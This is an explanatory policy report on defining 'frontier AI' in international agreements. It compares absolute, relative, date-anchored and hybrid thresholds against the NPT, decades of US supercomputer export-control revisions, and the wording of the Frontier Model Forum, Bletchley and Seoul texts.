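# Absolute and relative definitions of "frontier" AI in international agreements

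## Why a nuclear weapon can be defined once and a frontier model cannot

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time. Researchers and some governments have discussed international agreements under which states would limit such systems or refrain from building them, and several of the proposals borrow from nuclear weapons treaties. Such an agreement has to define frontier AI so that each state knows what it has promised and its neighbours can tell whether it has kept the promise. Drafters have two basic options. An absolute definition sets a fixed level of computing power or capability, which changes only by amendment. A relative definition compares each system with the leading one of the day, for example by covering every model whose developer used at least a tenth of the leader's computing power.

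The choice between an absolute and a relative definition matters because AI advances quickly. A fixed threshold that covers two or three models when diplomats agree on it may cover dozens a few years later, many of them cheap. Diplomats negotiating nuclear agreements never faced this problem in the same form.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1 July 1968 divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to get its own. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, accept control over them from anyone, or seek or receive help in making them. US officials described these two articles as the core of the draft treaty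 in a paper that the National Security Archive has since published.

The non-nuclear-weapon states get three things in return. Article IV confirms their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article V gives them a share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. They also get the assurance, which no article spells out, that their neighbours have given up the same weapon. To back that assurance, Article III obliges all non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

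The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, and it did not need to, because a device that destroys a city by fission or fusion is easy to tell from one that does not. The treaty's phrase "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" also closes the most obvious loophole, which is to claim that a bomb is meant for civil engineering, such as digging canals.

The danger of a nuclear weapon is also stable. A 1945-type bomb would do roughly the same damage to a city today as it did then, however much the leading arsenals have improved. So a state that gave up the bomb in 1970 gave up something still worth having, and worth forbidding, in 2026, and nobody needs to inspect the best American or Russian warhead to decide whether a crude device counts. The materials that IAEA inspectors track, uranium and plutonium, are just as stable, and plutonium-239 has a half-life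 of about 24,000 years.

The treaty's one time-dependent definition applies to states, not weapons. Under Article IX(3), a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China met the test. Under this date-anchored definition, India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could join only by giving the weapon up. Many states have resented the division into two classes ever since, but the cutoff date did not affect the meaning of "weapon". Members were able to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995 without changing what states promise not to make or acquire.

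Proposals for AI have drawn on this precedent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched an agreement whose members would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that meet shared safety standards. Belfield compared training an AI model to enriching uranium, since both depend on a scarce input and on large, visible plants. The comparison works for the plants but less well for what states would agree to forgo. Belfield defined frontier training runs as those "larger than any yet carried out", a definition relative to the rest of the field on a given day, and gave 10^26 operations as the figure for 2024. The controlled input also changes over time. AI chips, unlike plutonium, go out of date within years or even months, which Belfield counted as an advantage because buyers cannot stockpile them.

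Unlike a bomb, a finished model can also be copied. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model but only a handful to run it. The strongest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting a dangerous model therefore gives other states little assurance, because no state can prove that it kept no copy.

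### What there is to measure

Most proposals start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in 2023. A limit on compute is practical because a developer knows the number before training begins. As Belfield concedes, a limit on capability would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or released it.

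Capability is also hard to measure. It is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning that the best models score close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this with a statistical method that combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which each model has a capability score and each test a difficulty score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Even specialists are finding capability harder to measure as models improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

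Another candidate measure is pretraining loss, also expressed as perplexity. Developers first train a model to predict enormous quantities of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for it as a common yardstick among developers. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model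 but a worse score, 137 against 149. A treaty that limited loss alone would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more advanced model.

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute yields, and it rises as researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. Suppose it improves by a factor of a each year. A model that takes C operations to train in year t then performs about as well as one that would have taken C × a^t operations in year zero. The formula is a simplification, but it shows why a definition of frontier AI is hard to maintain. The best system keeps improving, and the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

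### How fast the frontier rises

Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. By that definition, frontier training compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Growth appears to have slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year (3.6 to 4.9). Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, whose huge compute totals came mostly from simulated games, lowers the later figure to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI recommended summarizing the growth as four- to fivefold a year.

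Those data stop in the spring of 2024, and newer evidence suggests that the trend is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would bring the largest model to about 3 × 10^27. Yet Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, rightly replied that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to have used more, and other developers keep their totals secret. Still,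 a model trained with a thirtieth of the compute that the old trend predicts can now be at or near the frontier, and outsiders had generally guessed too high.

Spending and chip sales help only indirectly. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year, but these budgets also pay for experiments and serving customers. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

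Measured capability, by contrast, has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time of METR's time-horizon measure fell from about seven months to about three and a half, which raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold. The acceleration coincides with heavier use of reinforcement learning and may be partly specific to the tasks that developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

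The most dramatic figure comes from pretraining loss. Using data OpenAI had just published, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is four to ten times, Radar Digital reports, and measures of capability show nothing comparable. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then released two years of ordinary research progress at once. If gw is right, the faster decline is a one-time catch-up, and a drafter who based a schedule of future limits on it would be extrapolating from one company's recovery.

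### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

According to Barnett, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls three- to sixtyfold a year, depending on the estimate. The low end comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who looked only at pretraining and covered 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's account of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a middle figure of about sixfold. The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some capability level with less compute than any earlier model. The line gave a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year, with later training stages included.

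Applying each rate for three years to a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today shows the consequences of the spread.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

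After three years at the sixfold rate, matching today's frontier capability would take one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take less than GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph and that Belfield puts at 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The second result is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that the highest rate can continue for three years from any given starting point.

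Part of the disagreement is over which rate to measure. In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the high figure is driven by a few models, above all Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the reader expected a result close to earlier work. Efficient rivals will always be able to match a wasteful leader quickly with less compute, which is little evidence of how fast the best methods are improving. Both rates matter to someone drafting a treaty, though. If a wasteful developer is the first to reach a dangerous capability, and the parties set their ceiling just below the compute that developer used, the ceiling could be obsolete within months. A ceiling based on an efficient developer's training run should last longer.

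The efficiency gained from a new technique can also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by only 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by four times in a run of 10^25. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the switch in 2017 and 2018 to the transformer, the design used in current language models, brought gains that grew with the size of the run. Rates of improvement that researchers estimate from very large runs may therefore exaggerate how soon a small group with a few chips could repeat the result.

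Anthropic's disclosure suggests that efficiency may instead be improving faster than the published rates. These studies rely on outside estimates of training compute, and they would understate progress if those estimates were too high by a larger margin for recent models than for older ones. Sixfold a year is a reasonable working figure, but it is too uncertain to base a treaty on. The price users pay for a given level of performance is also falling, faster than it has for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

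### Four kinds of definition

Let F(t) be the frontier at time t, measured in whatever unit the parties have chosen, and let m be a particular model's level in the same unit. The possible definitions differ in what they compare m with.

An absolute definition covers the model if m ≥ T, where T is a number written into the agreement.

A relative definition has two common forms. A fraction test, m ≥ k × F(t), covers every model that reaches a set fraction k of the frontier, say one tenth. A lag test, m ≥ F(t − L), covers every model at least as advanced as the leader was L years ago. If the frontier grows by a constant factor g each year, the two tests are equivalent, with k = g^(−L). At fourfold growth, a model with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 20 months behind; at 2.5-fold growth, it is about 30 months behind. The tests give different results when the pace changes. If growth stopped,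 a lag test would within L years cover only models that match the leader, whereas a fraction test would still cover every model above the set fraction. A capability index has no natural zero, so "a tenth of the leader's capability" has no clear meaning, and a relative limit on capability has to use a lag or a gap in points.

A date-anchored definition covers the model if m ≥ F(t₀), where t₀ is a named date. From that date on, it works like an absolute threshold, but the parties set it by agreeing on a day and can do the measuring later. The NPT uses its date to classify countries, and an AI agreement could also do this by giving special status to states whose developers had passed a certain level before the date.

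A hybrid definition states a relative aim and uses a fixed number as the working test. The number might be T = k × F(tᵣ), where tᵣ is the date of the most recent review. It stays in force until the next review.

Efficiency gains make a fixed compute threshold more permissive and a fixed capability threshold harder to enforce. Under a fixed compute threshold, the strongest model that a developer can lawfully train improves every year by the factor a. A fixed capability threshold continues to prohibit the same degree of danger, but the compute needed to cross it shrinks by the same factor, so more people can break the rule and fewer of them own hardware large enough for an inspector to notice. Barnett describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through its hardware would probably stop working.

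This explains why proposals disagree about whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield wrote that governments intended the 10^26 threshold to rise, so that it would affect only a small number of frontier systems. Barnett argues that a threshold must come down. Both are right given their aims. A regulator who wants to watch only the few largest developers has to raise the threshold as the frontier advances, while one who wants to keep a particular danger out of reach has to lower it as the compute needed to create that danger falls. Anthropic has already moved toward a lower threshold. McCandlish said that since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 FLOP as the regulatory threshold for large developers.

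An example shows how far the definitions diverge. Assume that frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and training efficiency sixfold. Today, model A leads with 10^26 FLOP, and a rival's weaker model B used 2 × 10^25. Three years later, A and B still exist, but model C leads with 6.4 × 10^27. Model D used 3 × 10^26, and model E, from a small developer, used 4.6 × 10^23 and performs as well as A.

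| Definition | Test | Covered today | Covered in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, compute | At least 10^25 FLOP | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Absolute, capability | At least as capable as A | A | A, C, D, E |
| Relative, fraction | At least a tenth of the leader's compute | A, B | C |
| Relative, lag | At least the leader's compute one year earlier | A | C |
| Date-anchored | At least the leader's compute today | A | A, C, D |
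| Hybrid | A tenth of the leader's compute at the last two-yearly review | A, B | C, D |

Only the capability line covers Model E, even though E matches a system that all of these definitions would have restricted three years earlier. Model A has not changed, but both relative definitions and the hybrid no longer cover it. A state that had promised to forgo frontier AI under any of those three definitions could now lawfully build A.

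Whether that is a defect depends on why A was dangerous. If A was dangerous because it could help someone design a pathogen, it still is, and the relative definitions no longer cover a dangerous model. If A was dangerous because it gave its owner an advantage over everyone else, for instance in breaking into computer networks whose defenders had nothing comparable, that advantage is gone by the time C and D exist. Nuclear weapons are dangerous in the first way no matter what else exists, which is why one definition could serve for more than half a century. Frontier models may be dangerous in either way, or both.

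Unlike the NPT, a relative definition also requires the parties to agree on a measurement of the leading model. Developers have mostly kept that figure to themselves, and the guesses about Claude show how far off outsiders can be. If the parties overestimate F(t), a threshold set at a tenth of it will be too high, and models they meant to restrict will fall below it.

Governments, legislators and companies have already drawn or proposed most of these lines, for supercomputers as well as for AI, and their experience bears on three questions. How well does each kind of definition work as the frontier rises, and who must update it? Should obligations expire once the capability a state gave up has spread to everyone else? How valuable is each definition to the states that accept restraint, given that what they gave up may be ordinary, or still lethal, ten years later?

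## Supercomputer export controls: a fixed line that had to keep moving

"Supercomputer", like "frontier AI", is a relative term. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, noted that people had used the word for whichever machines were fastest at a given time. Export law needs a firmer definition, because a manufacturer has to know before a sale whether it must ask permission. For about two decades, the United States and its allies therefore tried to define supercomputers by a performance figure, but ordinary computers kept overtaking that figure.

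The controls were meant to stop rival states from using Western machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. Since 1949 the allies had coordinated such restrictions on the Eastern Bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The restricted states had promised nothing, so the case is a poor guide to the bargain in a treaty, but it is more useful for understanding how a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

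### From a list of machines to a number

Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed approval to export nearly any computer to a communist country. This became unworkable once factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Department of Commerce lifted the requirement for a first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT. High-end machines remained under export controls. Japan had also begun to build them, so in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their exports.

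This first US–Japan arrangement tied its definition to the fastest machines of the day. For seven years it covered the ten or so highest-performing computers by name, according to Goodman and colleagues. But new models were added whenever they exceeded a fixed threshold of 100 Mflops, or millions of floating-point operations per second (a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total). By 1991, experts expected desktop computers to pass that threshold within the year. The number of sites to monitor would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, according to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991). The two governments had also never published their terms, and manufacturers came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary.

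Congress demanded a public definition in 1988. Commerce first proposed 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer, and then in 1990 proposed three thresholds of 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, with stricter safeguards at some destinations than at others. Before either proposal became final, the United States and Japan renegotiated. In 1991 they replaced the list of names with a single threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS are roughly equal to Mflops but also include other kinds of arithmetic.

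The table shows how the line moved from there. The figures up to 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues. The later MTOPS figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. *Export Controls* (1998) covers 1996, a later GAO report covers August 2000, and *Export Controls* (2002) covers the last increase. The 2006 figure comes from *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. From 1996 on, the table gives the lines for countries such as Russia and China.

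| Date | Line | What ordinary machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | About ten named machines, plus new ones above 100 Mflops | Desktops expected to pass 100 Mflops in 1991 |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Some workstations above the line by early 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Widely sold machines at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | 7,500 MTOPS forecast for late 1996 or 1997 |
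| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Over 16,000 MTOPS forecast for the end of the 1990s |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 | One maker selling a server near 190,000 MTOPS in May 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A single chip forecast for 2007 at 0.0384 weighted teraflops |

GAO counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS. The threshold grew about 2.4-fold a year on average, or doubled every ten months, though most of the revisions came in the last two years.

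Thresholds in less prominent parts of the rules became the most outdated. In 1998 the government raised its basic control level for computers from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS, so an exemption from one kind of review for controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS no longer exempted anything. The Bureau admitted in 2006 that this exemption had stayed in the regulations. Officials had repeatedly overlooked it. A separate anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a personal-computer chip of the 1980s. The 2006 rule converted that threshold to the new unit, as 0.00001 weighted teraflops, without raising it.

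The unit had also become outdated. Cheap processors had gained multimedia circuits, whose simple operations counted towards MTOPS and overstated the machines' scientific power by as much as a factor of two. The formula also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, special-order machines that apply one operation to a whole row of numbers at once. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a vector processor's speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3, so the 0.75 threshold is about 0.83 trillion operations a second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for one with ordinary chips.

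### Two provisions for a moving frontier

The *Export Administration Act of 1979* gave the U.S. Secretary of Commerce two ways to keep controls current. Under the first, called indexing, regulations "may, where appropriate, provide for annual increases in the performance levels" that require a licence. Goods that fall below the new level come off the control list unless another department objects and the Secretary agrees. The Act did not require indexing or set a formula for the size of the increase.

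The second provision, foreign availability, depends on the supply of goods abroad rather than on a schedule. If the Secretary finds that a restricted country can get comparable goods from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and quality to make an American licence requirement ineffective, the Secretary must drop the requirement unless the President determines that doing so would harm national security. An exporter's word alone is not enough evidence. If the President keeps the control, the President must open negotiations with the supplying governments to cut off the foreign source.

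Neither provision kept the supercomputer threshold up to date. The National Academies subpanel called the foreign availability procedure "seriously flawed". Terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no agreed working definitions, so each agency interpreted them to suit its own concerns, and the process focused on evidence that a product was already in use in a restricted country. Twelve years after the Act had authorized indexing, the subpanel was still asking the government to develop a workable method for it.

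It also endorsed seriously considering a purely relative definition, first proposed in 1988, which would control only the most powerful n percent of computers as measured by accepted benchmarks. It recommended that controls on most hardware expire automatically, after ten years for products costing $1 million or more and after two years for those costing $4,000 or less, and that agencies have a right to object. The United States and Japan adopted their fixed threshold of 195 MTOPS the same year. A percentage rule would have kept up with the market without revision, but officials would have needed a reliable count of the world's computers to apply it.

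### Congress slows the line down

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The third tier included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, where civilian buyers could now get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Seventeen computers then went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

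The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, had urged a House subcommittee to require licences for exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to all third-tier countries. Its *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the computer industry and the administration lobbied against the idea, and that Congress passed a compromise in November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above that threshold to a third-tier country, and they needed a licence if one of five agencies objected within ten days.

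The President could raise that figure, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, predicted that the "absurdity of this provision will become obvious within a short period of time". Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*.

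The line rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS at an average pace of 2.4-fold a year. If the market moved at that pace, a notification figure that matched it on the day of the report would be about 35% behind after a 180-day wait and about 13% behind after a 60-day wait. The wait applied only to the notification figure, so the President could raise the general licensing threshold immediately, and did so in August 2000.

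The 1997 law also required officials to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to a third-tier country, and it provided no way to raise that threshold. Reinsch complained that the checks would go on "in perpetuity". Congress later tied the checks to the adjustable level, but it never let the President remove China or Russia from the list of covered countries. The law bars the removal of any nuclear-weapon state outside NATO and uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of such a state. The two countries' status therefore depended on the treaty's 1967 cutoff date, even though the speed threshold could change.

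### The Stanford test

Goodman and colleagues tried to replace bargaining over the threshold with a method. They argued that export controls on computers rest on three premises. Controls have a purpose only if there are important military problems that only high-performance computers can solve, and hostile states able to use the answers. They can work only if the machines have features that make them possible to control.

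The third premise gives a lower bound, L, for any sensible threshold. L is the speed of the fastest computer that restricted countries already have or that governments can no longer keep from spreading. Whether governments can control a machine depends on factors such as its size and price, how many units the maker has sold, whether resellers handle it, and how easily an owner can upgrade it. The researchers estimated that governments lost the ability to control a model within about two years of its going on sale.

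The first premise gives an upper bound, U. The researchers asked practitioners for the smallest machine that would suffice for each military use, and U is the lowest of these minimum requirements that still lies above L. A threshold T makes sense only if L ≤ T ≤ U. A threshold below L burdens exporters without stopping anyone, and one above U allows a military use that the government could still have prevented.

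In mid-1995 the researchers put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of uses, mostly in weapons research and development, began at about 7,000. Another began at about 10,000 and included military weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. So any threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 satisfied the test, but the 1,500 threshold then in force did not.

The researchers expected L, the lower bound, to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would put it above the old upper bound of 7,000. A government that left its threshold at 7,000 would then be trying to control machines that anyone could get. Raising the threshold to 7,500 or more would make the control enforceable again, but the government would permanently lose control over uses that needed only 7,000. The upper bound would move to the next requirement on the list, somewhere between 7,500 and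 10,000, creating a new valid range. If L then rose steadily to the 16,000 they forecast for the end of the decade, it would pass 10,000 in about 1998 and the same thing would happen again.

The control therefore becomes ineffective for one use at a time. It loses its purpose altogether only when L has passed the last important requirement and no more demanding use has appeared. Goodman and colleagues thought faster machines would keep making new uses possible. They also noted that the requirement for any particular job falls as programmers find better methods, so L reaches it sooner. Algorithmic efficiency has the same effect in AI. Goodman and colleagues tentatively guessed that most national security uses were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by 2000.

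The range can also close from above if L catches up with the fastest computer in existence, because no threshold can then separate controllable from uncontrollable machines. The researchers said this could happen if manufacturers stopped building special supercomputers and buyers assembled their own from ordinary parts. By 2006, Chinese clusters built from such parts were on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, and the Bureau cited them as a reason for setting the line at 0.75.

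### GAO's objections and the government's replies

The administration relied heavily on the Stanford study for its 1996 revision. It set the civilian threshold at 7,000 MTOPS, the study's upper bound, but set the military threshold at 2,000, well below the study's lower bound. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the military figure.

GAO also criticized the study for calling machines uncontrollable without data on how many had been diverted or what it would cost to track them. The study's cutoffs were vague, since the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be 200 or several thousand. It examined only American military uses, although the government had asked for an assessment of what restricted countries could do. Goodman said the government did not collect enough information for such an assessment. GAO's own market survey found that third-tier countries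 could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. US manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign rivals, according to the testimony version of GAO's *Export Controls*.

The two sides were partly answering different questions, so both could be right about the same computer. GAO asked whether a foreign company would sell the machine, which is the test in the 1979 Act. Goodman and colleagues asked whether an American machine would reach a restricted country anyway once thousands were in circulation. GAO's complaint about missing evidence was fair, but a lack of foreign competitors did not show that the American machines would stay where their makers had shipped them.

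The team repeated its test in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which became much of the basis for another increase in 1999. GAO's criticism of the 2002 increase was harder to answer. In a report to Congress, the President had predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the report and found that only Unisys was making one. Others had no plans to, citing a lack of software and customers. Commerce had not done a foreign availability study because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

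Commerce replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but argued that they made no difference, since countries could get the same power by linking smaller computers. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked machines did not match a single high-performance computer.

Four years later, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over the alternatives. They had relied on the Top500 list, whose entries come from the computers' owners and makers. Commerce defended the list as reliable and said agencies had checked it against Defense Department test results. The Defense Department added that technology changed too fast for anyone to list every potential military use, as the 1997 law required.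 That may well be true, but GAO pointed out that the administration had not asked Congress to change the law.

### Who moved the line, and what waiting was worth

Pressure from manufacturers led to many of the increases. Their complaints helped bring about the 1991 renegotiation, and a letter from an industry coalition started the 2002 revision. In 1993, a government committee for promoting exports pushed for 2,000 MTOPS, and negotiators settled with Japan on 1,500. Goodman and colleagues observed that officials tended to put off reviews until industry pressure had built up, and recommended a review at least every twelve months.

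The line trailed the market by varying amounts. In mid-1995 it stood at about a third of the level that the Stanford team considered uncontrollable. The 2,000 MTOPS that Congress wrote into law in 1997 was about a quarter of the team's forecast for that year. By early 2002, however, the line was above nearly everything on sale. If officials can revise the line only occasionally, they have a reason to set it above the market, because a line that matches the market will be out of date within months.

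Buyers in restricted countries usually did not have to wait long for the line to rise above the computer they wanted. It rose an average of 2.4-fold a year, so a machine at ten times the line would fall below it in less than three years. A civilian institute in Moscow that wanted a 5,000 MTOPS computer needed a licence in mid-1995 but not by the following February. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between 2002 and 2006, Commerce attached extensive conditions to its licences for 29 computers. Under the 2006 line, 28 of them could be exported to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence or conditions.

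The value of those machines depended on what the buyer already knew. A Department of Energy study, which GAO summarized in 1998, concluded that China's nuclear programme had the most to gain from high-performance computers, especially if a test ban prevented it from testing weapons. After their own tests that May, India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia had less to gain because of its long testing experience. A new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. The House Select Committee judged in *High Performance Computers* (1999) that China was already using such computers for nuclear weapons work, and that workstations recently acquired from the United States had greatly increased its computing power.

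The Defense Department argued in 2006 that exported computers mattered less over time, because systems last only three to six years and many were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer the US government no longer finds useful may still have military value to another country. Goodman and colleagues had made a related argument in discussing the F-22 fighter, that once engineers have solved a design problem of a given size on one computer, any comparable computer can solve it again. A buyer who waited a few years for the control line to rise was still behind the United States, but could do the work that the line had originally prevented.

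## Summit declarations: the frontier as whatever matches the most advanced model

Officials who controlled supercomputer exports set a numerical threshold and then had to keep raising it. Between July 2023 and May 2024, companies and diplomats wrote the first international texts on frontier AI. Their three definitions use no numerical threshold and instead compare a model with the most advanced ones in existence. The definitions are worded similarly but, read strictly, cover different models.

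### Three wordings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Their announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined "frontier models" as large, versatile systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The organisers' discussion paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, kept this comparison but also included some narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) whose capabilities could cause harm.

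Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) repeats the discussion paper's definition almost word for word but drops "today's", so a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds "the most advanced models".

The Forum's definition uses "exceed", which excludes a model that only equals the most advanced one. "Today's" in the Bletchley definition could mean the day of signing, which would anchor the definition to that date, or the day someone applies it. The Seoul definition omits "today's", so its most natural reading is that the frontier moves with the field. The drafters may not have intended any of these differences, since none of the texts was legally binding, but a treaty lawyer would have to settle them.

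### Who is in scope

Suppose model P comes out on the day of signing and scores 100 on an agreed capability test. The best score has been rising by 20 points a year. Model Q, three months behind, scores 95, and model R, a year behind, scores 80. Three months after the signing, a company releases model S, which scores 105.

| Definition | In scope on signing day | In scope once S is out |
|---|---|---|
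| Forum, 2023 | None | S if compared only with earlier models, otherwise none |
| Bletchley, "today" as the day of signing | P | P, S |
| Bletchley, "today" as the current day | P | S |
| Seoul | P | S |
| Forum, current definition | P, Q | P, Q, S |

The Forum's founding definition excludes even P, because no model can exceed itself. The founders were presumably thinking of the next generation of models. But they also limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models as the Forum defined them. Because a deployed model is an existing model, a strict reading of that rule would have excluded the founders.

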